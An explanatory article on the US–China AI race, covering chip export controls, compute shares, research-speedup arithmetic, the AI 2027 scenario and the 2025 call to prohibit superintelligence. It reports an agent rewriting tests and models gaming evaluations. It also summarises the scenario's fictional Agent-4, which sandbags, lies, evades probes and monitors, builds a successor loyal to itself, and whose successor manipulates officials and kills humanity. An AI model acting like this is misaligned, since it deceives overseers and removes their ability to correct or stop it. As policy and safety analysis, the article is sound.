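# The AI race between the United States and China, and the efforts to halt or slow it

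## Who is racing, and towards what

The AI race is the competition to build the most capable artificial intelligence before anyone else. Calling it a race implies that each developer or country moves faster than it otherwise would because it fears a rival will reach powerful AI first. The research group Epoch AI, in *Geopolitics of AI*, puts the United States and China far ahead of every other country, so most of the debate about racing concerns those two.

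Many researchers think the competition pushes developers to accept dangers they would otherwise avoid. Some want governments to ban the most powerful systems, while others want both countries to slow down together under an agreement that each can verify. American officials mostly answer that losing to China would be worse. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News in *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* that China's government sees calls to slow down as an American attempt to stay ahead.

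### What they are trying to build

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a capable person. A firm could have one such system do its bookkeeping in January and its contracts in February, with no more supervision than a new employee needs. Today's systems are better at some kinds of work than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) describes how the company uses its own AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. It reports that the agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring a training run, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

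Superintelligence means AI much better than the best humans at essentially every intellectual task, which is a good deal more than AGI. Chess programs already have that kind of margin over the world champion, but only at chess, while a superintelligence would also have it in physics, military planning, software and persuasion. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI itself treats the risks of such systems as potentially catastrophic and says nobody should deploy one without being able to control it.

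The word "superintelligence" has recently gained a second, much looser meaning. Since September 2026 the Trump administration has used "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI. The Commerce Department's export office announced a new rule that November in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), where the "super intelligence" chips are the AI chips that data centres already use. A proposal to prohibit superintelligence uses the word in its narrower sense and would not prohibit all AI.

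A trained model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called model weights, which training adjusts repeatedly until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek puts its weights online for anyone to download, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on their own guarded systems and sell access. A thief who copied the weights would have the trained model without paying for the training, and a developer that has published its weights cannot take back the copies others have downloaded.

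Another concern is misalignment, which means that an AI has aims or habits its developers did not intend. In a minor case, a programmer asks an agent to fix a program so that it passes its tests, and the agent rewrites the tests instead. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often exploit loopholes in evaluations and distinguish tests from real use, which makes misalignment harder to catch before release. A misaligned coding agent usually wastes only a few hours of work, but the worry about superintelligence is that nobody would be able to correct it.

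### Companies and countries

The main American developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Meta, the owner of Facebook; and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which took over his AI firm xAI in 2026. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek and the e-commerce group Alibaba, followed closely by younger firms such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Huawei, the telecoms manufacturer, matters mostly for its chips, which Chinese developers use when they cannot get American ones.

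The historian Niall Ferguson distinguishes two AI races in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), one between about five companies ("perhaps just two") and the other between two superpowers. The companies compete for customers, investors and a few hundred elite engineers, while the governments compete for military and economic power. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which the Wilson Center reviewed in *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence".

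The race between companies and the race between countries need different remedies. Congress could slow the company race at home with a law that binds OpenAI, Anthropic and Google alike, so that none of them would fall behind the others. The same law would not restrain DeepSeek. Slowing the race between countries requires either an agreement or a decision by each government to hold back for its own reasons.

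In practice, the race between the two countries serves as a constant argument against regulating the race between companies. In May 2026 President Trump postponed an order on government checks of new models, telling reporters that it might get in the way of America's lead over China. According to Ferguson, the version Trump signed in June only asks some companies to submit models voluntarily. Ferguson hopes that better relations between the two countries could instead take some of the pressure off the companies.

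American AI companies also compete with each other, and their interests can conflict with their government's. Anthropic gets most of its computing power from Google and Amazon, and Google is one of its chief rivals. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, wants to sell to Chinese customers whom the US government is trying to hold back.

### Compute and the chip controls

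Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI. Researchers often measure it in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, as Inside Privacy noted in *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. One Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of recent years, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at peak speed, so it would take more than 3,000 years to complete such a run. A hundred thousand of them could finish in about twelve days at full speed, though real runs are well below that speed. Running AI agents and experimenting on the next model also require compute.

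America has far more AI compute than China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute, with Google alone owning about a quarter, and that all Chinese companies together owned just over 5% at the end of 2025. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese firms rent abroad, so it understates what they can use.

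The supply chain is also narrow. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that Nvidia accounts for over 60% of world AI compute and that one Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of the chips inside AI data centres. Washington therefore has few companies to regulate if it wants to limit what China can buy.

The United States limits China's access to advanced chips through export controls, which require a company to get a government licence before it ships certain chips to certain buyers. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* dates the policy to October 2022. A year later the United States tightened the rules, partly to stop Nvidia from selling chips it had designed to fall just under the limits. US officials argue that the chips used for commercial AI can also strengthen China's military and intelligence services.

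The United States has since both loosened and tightened the policy. In January 2026 the Commerce Department loosened it for Nvidia's H200, a strong chip but not the company's best. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials now judge export applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. Sellers must show, among other things, that the exports will not delay orders for American customers, and that China will receive no more than half as much of a product as American customers do.

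A limit of half is generous. According to licensing data that a House committee released and Reuters reported, the administration approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Epoch AI's shares imply that Chinese companies owned the equivalent of about a million H100s at the end of 2025. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so that total would nearly double if most of the approved chips are H200s and Nvidia delivers them. Neither condition is certain, because approved chips may not be delivered and the figure also includes chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD.

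Chinese developers have also got round the controls without shipping chips to China, by renting servers in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented computing abroad could make up a quarter of China's AI capacity by the end of 2026.

A November 2026 rule targets Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Data centres abroad now need a licence for these chips if they provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies, and so do most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Barik's *Why US is tightening AI chip restrictions amid the Nvidia-China controversy* puts the threshold for remote access at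 12 million units of Total Processing Performance, the US government's measure of chip capability. About 570 chips at the January rule's performance limit would reach that threshold, a tiny fraction of the number in a modern AI data centre.

It is hard to tell from this what the controls have achieved, but they clearly have not stopped Chinese AI. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher whom Singh cites, reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group built their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American companies may not sell to China. The controls have also made room for a domestic supplier. Epoch AI found that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's leading source of AI compute after official Nvidia exports paused, at least by the chips' rated speed. Still, a 5% share against 70% is a large handicap, and restricting chips remains the first measure American officials turn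 to.

### How AI research could speed itself up

A lead of a few months could be worth more than a few months, because AI is getting better at AI research and progress may speed up as a result. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and developers now speak of recursive self-improvement.

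Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how AI has taken on more of the company's own development work. Until 2023 people wrote all the code. Then they pasted in short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 agents edited whole files. Now agents run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the final stage, an AI would design and train its successor without human help. Anthropic has not reached that stage and does not consider it inevitable.

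A common measure of the effect is the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 2, a year's worth of progress takes six months. Whether the process then runs away depends on how much each generation of AI speeds up research and how much more work each one takes to build. Suppose each generation makes research *r* times faster than the one before, but also takes *d* times as much work because the easy discoveries come first. The time to build each generation then changes by a factor of *d*/*r*. If the first new generation takes 12 months, the second takes 12 × *d*/*r* months.

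With *r* = 3 and *d* = 1.5, successive generations take 12 months, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, so in theory an unlimited number of them fit into two years. In practice, chips, electricity and the time experiments take would become limits long before that. If the two numbers are swapped, the generations take 12 months, 24, 48, and progress slows down even though AI is still helping a great deal. So evidence that AI speeds up research does not by itself establish that an explosion is coming.

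Suppose the follower needs six months to match what the leader can do today, and the leader's multiplier reaches 5 and stays there. In those six months the leader does 30 months' worth of ordinary research, so the gap in ability is five times as large as a six-month lead used to mean. The follower is still six months behind if it takes the same path, but six months might now separate two quite different kinds of weapon or cyberattack. Pausing also gives up more progress, since three months at a multiplier of 5 equals 15 months of ordinary research. Much of the drama in AI 2027, a forecast written as a scenario, comes from this arithmetic.

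The multiplier is probably well above 1 at the leading companies now, though the evidence is poor. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but code is only an input, so this doesn't mean that progress is eight times as fast. OpenAI's figures are more relevant because they measure research tasks. Between March and October 2026, the share its agents could finish of tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%, though OpenAI says humans remain central to the work. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports a measure of results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR found that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast this year on certain tasks as in earlier years, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI's role in research. If those figures are right, progress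 on those tasks would have been 1.2 times the old pace without the added help from AI, instead of 2 times, so the multiplier for them would be about 1.7.

Compute may limit how much coding agents speed up AI research. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. The researchers seem to find compute harder to spare than staff, and writing code faster does not by itself produce more chips.

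Outsiders have little evidence to check any of this against. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or to rule out in advance, and that public knowledge depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. The companies are at least open about their goals. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and it aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

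### Dates

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, publishes an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The leading laboratories carry on.
- November 2023: Governments, including the American and the Chinese, hold the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England.
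- January 2025: The Biden administration extends chip licensing to the whole world. In May, days before the rule takes effect, the Trump administration announces that it will not enforce it.
- April 2025: The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, publishes AI 2027. Its authors present it as a forecast and not as a recommendation.
- July 2025: The White House publishes its AI Action Plan.
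- October 2025: A public statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support. It does not concern AGI or AI in general.
- January 2026: The United States opens the way to case-by-case licences for H200 sales to China.
- May 2026: Trump and President Xi Jinping meet in Beijing. China's government announces that they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI; the White House does not confirm it.
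- June 2026: Anthropic warns that AI could soon help build its own successors, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company is urging an industrywide pause. Xi warns of a "loss of control" of the technology.
- September 2026: The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic call for pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Trump dismisses warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy". CBS News gives September 24 as the date for Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Washington.
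- November 2026: The United States restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad.
- December 2026: Congress is due to pass its annual defence bill, which may include the Chip Security Act, one of several proposals to tighten export controls.

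## The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows the AI race month by month from mid-2025 to October 2027. By then an American company has an AI that may be deceiving it, a Chinese rival is two months behind, and a committee has to vote on whether to continue. The scenario has two endings. If the committee votes to continue, a superintelligent AI kills almost all humans in 2030. If it votes to slow down, humans survive, but a small group of Americans controls the AI and could use it to rule the world.

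### Who wrote it, and how

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project. He was already known for a 2021 forecast that anticipated export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, and Thomas Larsen used to run the Center for AI Policy, a group that advises American policymakers. Romeo Dean, then a Harvard student, worked out the forecasts of computing power and security. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, volunteered to rewrite the drafts to make them more engaging. He takes no credit for the forecast itself in *Introducing AI 2027*, the announcement on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

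Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that he wrote the first draft in early 2024, over a year before publication. The team started from the present and wrote one period at a time, asking what would happen next, until the story ended. They scrapped the draft and started again many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments and companies in a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people.

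*AI 2027* states near the top that it "is not a recommendation or exhortation". In *Footnotes*, Kokotajlo and Lifland add that they hope none of it happens. The slowdown ending is not a recommendation either. The authors think slowing down is the better choice at the vote, but they reject many of the other choices in that ending, and they later published their own proposals. The year in the title was their single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

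Lifland told AXRP that the authors tried to get the scenario's main points right, such as the timing, the misalignment and the government's involvement, and then filled in specifics that they knew were individually unlikely. The bioweapon of 2030 is one of those specifics, whereas AI 2027's *Summary* lists the pressure that a close rival puts on safety as one of the main conclusions.

### The race up to August 2027

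The leading American company in the story is OpenBrain and the leading Chinese one is DeepCent. Both are fictional, to avoid singling out a real company. OpenBrain's American competitors are three to nine months behind it. OpenBrain wants to beat them as well as China, so it concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research.

By early 2026, a model called Agent-1 gives OpenBrain a progress multiplier of 1.5. AI 2027 applies the multiplier only to improvements in algorithms, the methods that turn compute into ability, which account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from adding compute, which continues at its normal speed. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress only about five times as fast.

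In mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and its best models are about six months behind OpenBrain's. Kokotajlo and Lifland put China's stock at the equivalent of three million H100 chips, twice as many as a year earlier. Just over half of the increase comes from Huawei and almost a third from smuggling.

China's leader, who had distrusted software companies, now decides to catch up. The government begins to merge the country's AI research under DeepCent and sends over 80% of new chips to one huge, secure site beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. The joint project uses almost half of China's AI compute at first and about three quarters by August 2027. American companies have far more compute in total but divide it among competing projects, so DeepCent still has about half as much as OpenBrain in early 2027.

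In February 2027 China steals the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage because the Chinese site has closed its outside connections. Both countries move forces around Taiwan. DeepCent can now use Agent-2 to speed up its own research, which makes the race much closer.

OpenBrain's multiplier then climbs steeply, according to AI 2027:

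| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best model | Multiplier | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Writes code well under careful management |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Nearly matches the best human research engineers |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Writes code better than any human |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 10 | Leaves most of OpenBrain's staff with nothing useful to add |
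| August 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 25 | Dominates AI research |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | about 50 | Does AI research better than any human |

In March OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, but the multiplier reaches only 4, because experiments still need compute and each extra unit of coding labour helps less than the one before. Larger increases come once AI also becomes good at choosing which experiments to run, a skill AI 2027 calls research taste.

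AI 2027 forecasts how long the later steps would take by estimating the time human researchers would need for each one without AI and dividing it by the speed-up from AI. Lifland gave AXRP the example of a step that would take humans three years, but about seven months with research going five times as fast. In the scenario, OpenBrain automates coding in March 2027 and, if it doesn't slow down, reaches superintelligence that December.

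The race also removes some of the people who might object. In May the government demands security clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models, and staff who sympathise with AI safety lose their access or their jobs because they might leak. In July the trailing American companies realise they are losing and ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but by then OpenBrain has the President's support.

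In August, American companies have 70% of the world's AI compute, including OpenBrain's 20%, and China has 10%. The White House believes it must keep going or lose catastrophically to China. Officials prepare a plan to take data centres from the trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain, and they ask the Pentagon for a plan to attack China's data centres. They also discuss an arms control treaty, but would rather extend America's lead. China wants a treaty because it expects to lose the race, but its approaches to American diplomats make no progress.

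### The decision of October 2027

In September OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a human. The company makes a year's worth of progress on algorithms every week, and its own researchers can barely follow the work.

Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute Agent-4's misalignment to its training, which mostly rewards success at difficult tasks. A small part rewards honesty, but outside a few areas where someone can check the answers, the process cannot distinguish honest answers from ones that only look honest. Training therefore reinforces whatever gets the best scores. Agent-4 ends up with a drive to succeed at tasks and advance AI research, and it treats OpenBrain's rules as an annoyance. Earlier models lied to please people or hide their failures, but Agent-4 plans to build its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain.

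Readers know all this, but OpenBrain has only indirect evidence. Agent-3 monitors Agent-4. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment research tasks, although noise should normally make a model worse. One explanation is that Agent-4 has been underperforming on purpose and the noise disrupts its ability to do so.

OpenBrain also has probes, which look for telltale patterns in a model's internal activity. They suggest that Agent-4 thinks about deception and AI takeover surprisingly often, sometimes when its work gives it no reason to. But Agent-4's alignment research requires it to think about such topics some of the time, and the probes are prone to false alarms. In a separate experiment, OpenBrain's researchers deliberately train misaligned models and find that their methods would fail to detect or correct them. Agent-4 could therefore be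 scheming without OpenBrain's knowledge, but the experiment is no evidence that it is.

The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, go back to Agent-3, and use it to design a more transparent system, even if that system is less capable. In October someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. The public is furious, and several governments, including China's, demand a pause. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials, which has to decide whether to shelve Agent-4.

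The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the whole project now depends on Agent-4. They argue that if OpenBrain keeps trusting it, there is a serious chance of an AI takeover. Agent-4 already handles the company's cybersecurity and has a large part in its daily operations, so waiting would presumably make it harder to remove.

Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is only two months behind. At a multiplier of 50, two months equals about eight years of ordinary research on algorithms, so they see a great deal to lose. They think a slowdown would sacrifice America's lead unless the government sabotaged DeepCent, probably by bombing it, or negotiated a last-minute treaty, and both options seem extreme and unlikely to them. OpenBrain's chief executive instead proposes extra safety training and closer monitoring,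 which would let the company continue at almost full speed.

The researchers cannot prove that Agent-4 is misaligned, and the tests that might prove it would take time. Their opponents, who cannot show that it is safe, object to the delay. The strength of that objection depends on how much time OpenBrain has.

### How long the lead would last

AI 2027 puts DeepCent two months behind OpenBrain, meaning that DeepCent is now where OpenBrain was two months ago. If OpenBrain stopped, DeepCent would take longer than two months to catch up, because it is slower. AI 2027 doesn't calculate how long it would take, but its figures allow an estimate.

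In August DeepCent is about where OpenBrain was in June. The multipliers fit this, since OpenBrain's was 10 in June and DeepCent's is 10 in August. OpenBrain took two months to get from its June position to its August one. DeepCent moves at about half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute, so it should need twice as long to cover the same ground:

2 months ÷ ½ = 4 months

In August, OpenBrain's lead is roughly four months, measured by how long DeepCent would need to match what OpenBrain can already do. If OpenBrain stopped then, DeepCent would catch up in about December.

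This figure is only rough. Suppose the two companies would be equally fast without AI and differ only in their multipliers. OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 10 to 25 between June and August, averaging about 17.5, so in two months it makes about 35 months of ordinary progress. DeepCent would need three and a half months to match that at a steady multiplier of 10, and less if its multiplier also rose. Either way, OpenBrain's lead is probably more than two months.

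The committee in October faces much the same gap. If its members think they have two months, they will want a very quick answer about Agent-4. With four months, they could investigate for longer and still restart level with DeepCent and with more compute. But a pause would not stop DeepCent from spending those months building a system that might be just as misaligned.

### If OpenBrain continues

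In the first ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain retrains it slightly and the warning signs go away, but the misalignment remains. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

Agent-4 never tries to escape from OpenBrain's data centres. Lifland explained on the AXRP podcast that an escaped AI would have few chips to run on, and that people would unite against it if they noticed. An AI that stays gets more responsibility as first the company and then the government come to depend on it. The race encourages this dependence, because each country expects to fall behind if it holds its AI back while the other does not.

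Agent-5 is better at office politics than any group of humans. It makes sure that the committee sees evidence in Agent-5's favour and nothing alarming. In November DeepCent is three months behind, and China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause. He fears that the United States could use its AI to overthrow his government, and his own experts have persuaded him that misalignment is a real danger. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why America should stop when it is winning. The race continues even though the American lead has grown since October, when the argument against stopping was that the lead was too short.

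By the end of 2027, the most powerful officials have access to Agent-5 and increasingly rely on it. In 2028, it convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AI makes the same argument about the United States in Beijing. Both countries let AI run special economic zones full of robot factories, and by the end of the year the factories are producing a million robots a month.

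In 2029 the two countries' AIs propose a peace treaty, under which a joint successor called Consensus-1 replaces them both. The two governments believe it will serve both peoples, but it serves the two misaligned AIs that designed it. By 2030 Consensus-1 has enough robots and factories that it no longer needs humans. It releases biological weapons in the world's major cities and kills nearly everyone.

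AI 2027 puts humans' last plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027, more than two years before anyone dies. Its authors are less sure about extinction. Lifland told AXRP that he puts the chance of a misaligned AI killing everyone below 50%, because keeping humans alive would take very few of its resources. He said many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario.

### If OpenBrain slows down

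The second ending starts with the same evidence and gap, but public pressure and its own fears lead the committee to vote 6–4 to slow down. Two members voting differently would be enough to reverse that decision. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, and brings in several dozen outside researchers. The researchers question isolated copies about their earlier work, catch them telling contradictory lies, and get Agent-4 shut down.

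OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1, which reasons in plain English that people can read. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it cannot plot for long without someone noticing. It is also a much weaker researcher, with a research multiplier of 20 compared with Agent-4's 70.

By December 2027 OpenBrain has lost its lead, and DeepCent has AI of similar ability. Based on the arithmetic above, OpenBrain would have kept its lead until about February 2028 if it had simply stopped in October. It loses the lead sooner because it went back to a weaker model.

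The President has meanwhile used the Defense Production Act, which gives the government emergency powers over industry, to close the AGI projects of OpenBrain's five leading American competitors. These companies sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world total from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. American cyberattacks also slow DeepCent, and by February 2028 OpenBrain is ahead again, with a multiplier of 200 against DeepCent's 150. In this ending OpenBrain recovers with drastic help from the government, so the pause does not hand the future to China as the majority in the first ending feared it would.

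China wants both countries to slow down and considers going to war if they don't. Talks between the two governments fail in December because neither wants to be seen to give in and neither trusts the other to comply. In February the President decides to try to win the race outright. OpenBrain builds the first superintelligence, Safer-4, in April. Some of the company's researchers beg for more time to check that it is aligned, but OpenBrain goes ahead because DeepCent is close behind.

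Safer-4 is aligned, but China's AI is not, because DeepCent couldn't slow down without falling further behind and used a quick alignment method that failed. The Chinese AI secretly offers to betray its government in return for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4 reports the offer to the White House, and the two AIs draw up a treaty that ends the arms race. Around 2030, a coup planned by AI replaces China's government with an elected one, and the United States in effect controls a new world government.

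The ending isn't clearly good for Americans either. Safer-4 obeys the Oversight Committee, which by then consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe how some of its members might seize power. A few executives could secretly make the AI loyal to themselves and have it build the same loyalty into each new model, until AIs loyal to them ran the army and the government. They would then not need the support of soldiers and officials, as an ordinary dictator does.

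As a precaution, the full committee must approve changes to the AI's rules, and members can read one another's conversations with the AI. Both parties also get the same help from it before the 2028 election. AI 2027 describes this arrangement as unlikely to last, because the public would eventually realise how much power the committee has. The committee would then either give up that power or use the AI to subvert democracy, and AI 2027 describes both outcomes as plausible. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that such a group would be too divided to be crushingly dictatorial, but that its rule could fairly be called "technofeudalism".

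AI 2027 also relies on some luck to reach even its good ending. Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors spent a while trying to write a good ending in which solving alignment took longer than two or three months. They had trouble finding one that seemed realistic, because it required government concessions they found hard to believe.

### What the scenario claims about racing

AI 2027 predicts that an international race to superintelligence will lead developers to cut corners on safety, and it depicts one way this could happen. The size of OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent matters most when the evidence about Agent-4 is ambiguous. The committee would presumably stop if OpenBrain had proof that Agent-4 was plotting against it, no matter how close DeepCent was. Without any warning signs, it would continue even with a huge lead.

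A company two years ahead could shelve a suspicious model for six months to study it and still be far in front. With a lead of only two months, a company will want proof of danger before it stops but will think it has no time to look for any, so it will treat an ambiguous warning as a reason to continue.

This could happen in 2035 as easily as in 2027, so the argument doesn't depend on the date. It does need several other assumptions:

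- The rival is close, and the people in charge know it. In the story this takes both a successful theft and the merger of China's AI research.
- A few months' difference in AI is worth a great deal. That is easier to believe if AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence in nine months, as it does in the story. Lifland's median for this step is now about two years, and he gives it roughly a one in five chance of taking more than ten. If progress is that slow, a pause of a few months gives up much less.
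- The AI is misaligned, but the signs are ambiguous. Lifland says that he is generally confused about how likely alignment is to go well. The authors also acknowledge that misalignment would be much easier to notice if AI still reasoned in readable English when it began to automate research.
- A pause would settle the question in time. In the slowdown ending, outside researchers expose Agent-4 within weeks. If they had needed years, a lead of four months would have been almost as useless as one of two.
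- The two governments cannot agree to stop together. China seeks a deal in both endings before superintelligence arrives, and never gets one in time. If each side could trust the other to comply, the United States could pause without losing its lead.
- The people who decide care more about losing to China than about an uncertain risk from their own AI.

Self-interest may also explain the committee's choice. AI 2027 notes that the company leaders and defence officials who make the decision stand to lose a lot of power if they slow down. They might therefore have carried on even without Chinese competition, and used China as an excuse. Events in November support this, since by then DeepCent has fallen further behind and China is offering to stop. The short lead may win over the undecided members in October, but it can't be the only reason OpenBrain keeps going.

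Judging the committee by what happens next can be misleading. AI 2027 makes Agent-4 misaligned, so readers of the race ending know that the majority was wrong. The committee members have only some odd test results and a memo. AI 2027 acknowledges that such test methods can produce false alarms, and if these results had been false alarms, the majority's choice would have looked sensible.

Lifland also now doubts that a single American company would be clearly ahead, as in the story, and thinks a close race between several is more likely. He told AXRP that OpenAI probably was ahead when the team began writing in early 2024, and that the draft was hard to change once the gap had narrowed. A close race would make it harder for one small group to take control, because different companies would control different AIs. But it could also increase the pressure, since the companies don't trust each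 other and would be racing one another as well as China. OpenBrain could then face the same choice over Agent-4 even if DeepCent were years behind.

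## The call to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause, published its Statement on Superintelligence. Apart from a short preamble, the statement consists of a call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would end only on two conditions: a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in" for building it. AI 2027, published six months earlier, was not a recommendation, but its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, signed the statement.

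### What the prohibition would cover

The preamble, quoted in Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), requires only that the AI outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. An AI that beat everyone at mathematics, law and programming but was bad at managing people might meet the press release's definition but not the preamble's. The preamble's definition is the better one to use, since people read it when they signed.

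Neither definition covers AGI, which only has to match a capable person. Some outlets confused the two. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) replaces superintelligence with AGI in its headline and most of the article. The signatories may have added to the confusion, because one endorsement in Hardin's press release, from the former White House official Jon Wolfsthal, is about AGI.

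The prohibition could still affect AGI in practice. If an AGI could improve itself into a superintelligence within months, a regulator would have to step in before anyone had built a superintelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes as thezvi and signed the Statement, reads it roughly this way in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, where he takes it to mean that nobody should do anything with a substantial chance of directly bringing superintelligence about. He adds that the loudest critics think superintelligence is years away, and if they are right, the rule would change almost nothing for years. This point becomes less reassuring as AI models improve.

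### Who would judge the two conditions

The Statement doesn't name a judge for either condition. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and the institute's president, proposed one in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a November 2025 debate published by the podcast host Shapira. Ball had helped write the White House's AI Action Plan. Tegmark wants to copy the way the United States approves drugs. A company would submit figures on the benefits and harms of its system, and experts with no money at stake would decide whether to approve it.

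He also pointed to nuclear reactors. Before construction can begin, builders must show that they expect less than one meltdown in 10,000 years. Reactor designers can base that calculation on well-understood physics, but no comparable theory predicts what a superintelligence would do. Tegmark and three students tried to calculate how often one popular control method would fail, and in their most optimistic scenario it failed 92% of the time.

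It is also unclear how much dissent a "broad" consensus allows. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both signed, but Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with them, has criticised warnings like theirs, The Decoder reported. LeCun's confidence would not be enough to lift the prohibition, while lasting doubts among researchers who agree with Hinton and Bengio could keep it in place indefinitely. This is presumably intended, since it leaves the burden of proof with those who want to build superintelligence. Scientists must also agree that superintelligence *will* be developed safely, so they would need both a method that works and trust that developers will use it.

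"Strong public buy-in" could mean a vote, a law or a good result in a poll, and the Statement does not specify which country's public has to agree. This condition is separate from safety. People could refuse a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe, and some signatories probably would. Tegmark told Ball that Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw loss of control as a threat to national security. Solving the control problem would satisfy Mullen, but not necessarily Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, who objected that workers would come to depend on handouts, or the religious leaders who saw an affront to human dignity.

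### Who signed, and who did not

Besides Hinton, Bengio and Bannon, the first signatories included Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; Prince Harry and his wife Meghan; and the Pope's adviser on AI. Castanet's report describes the inclusion of Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck as an attempt to reach Trump's supporters while his staff were loosening limits on AI. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* also lists two prominent Chinese scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, as signatories.

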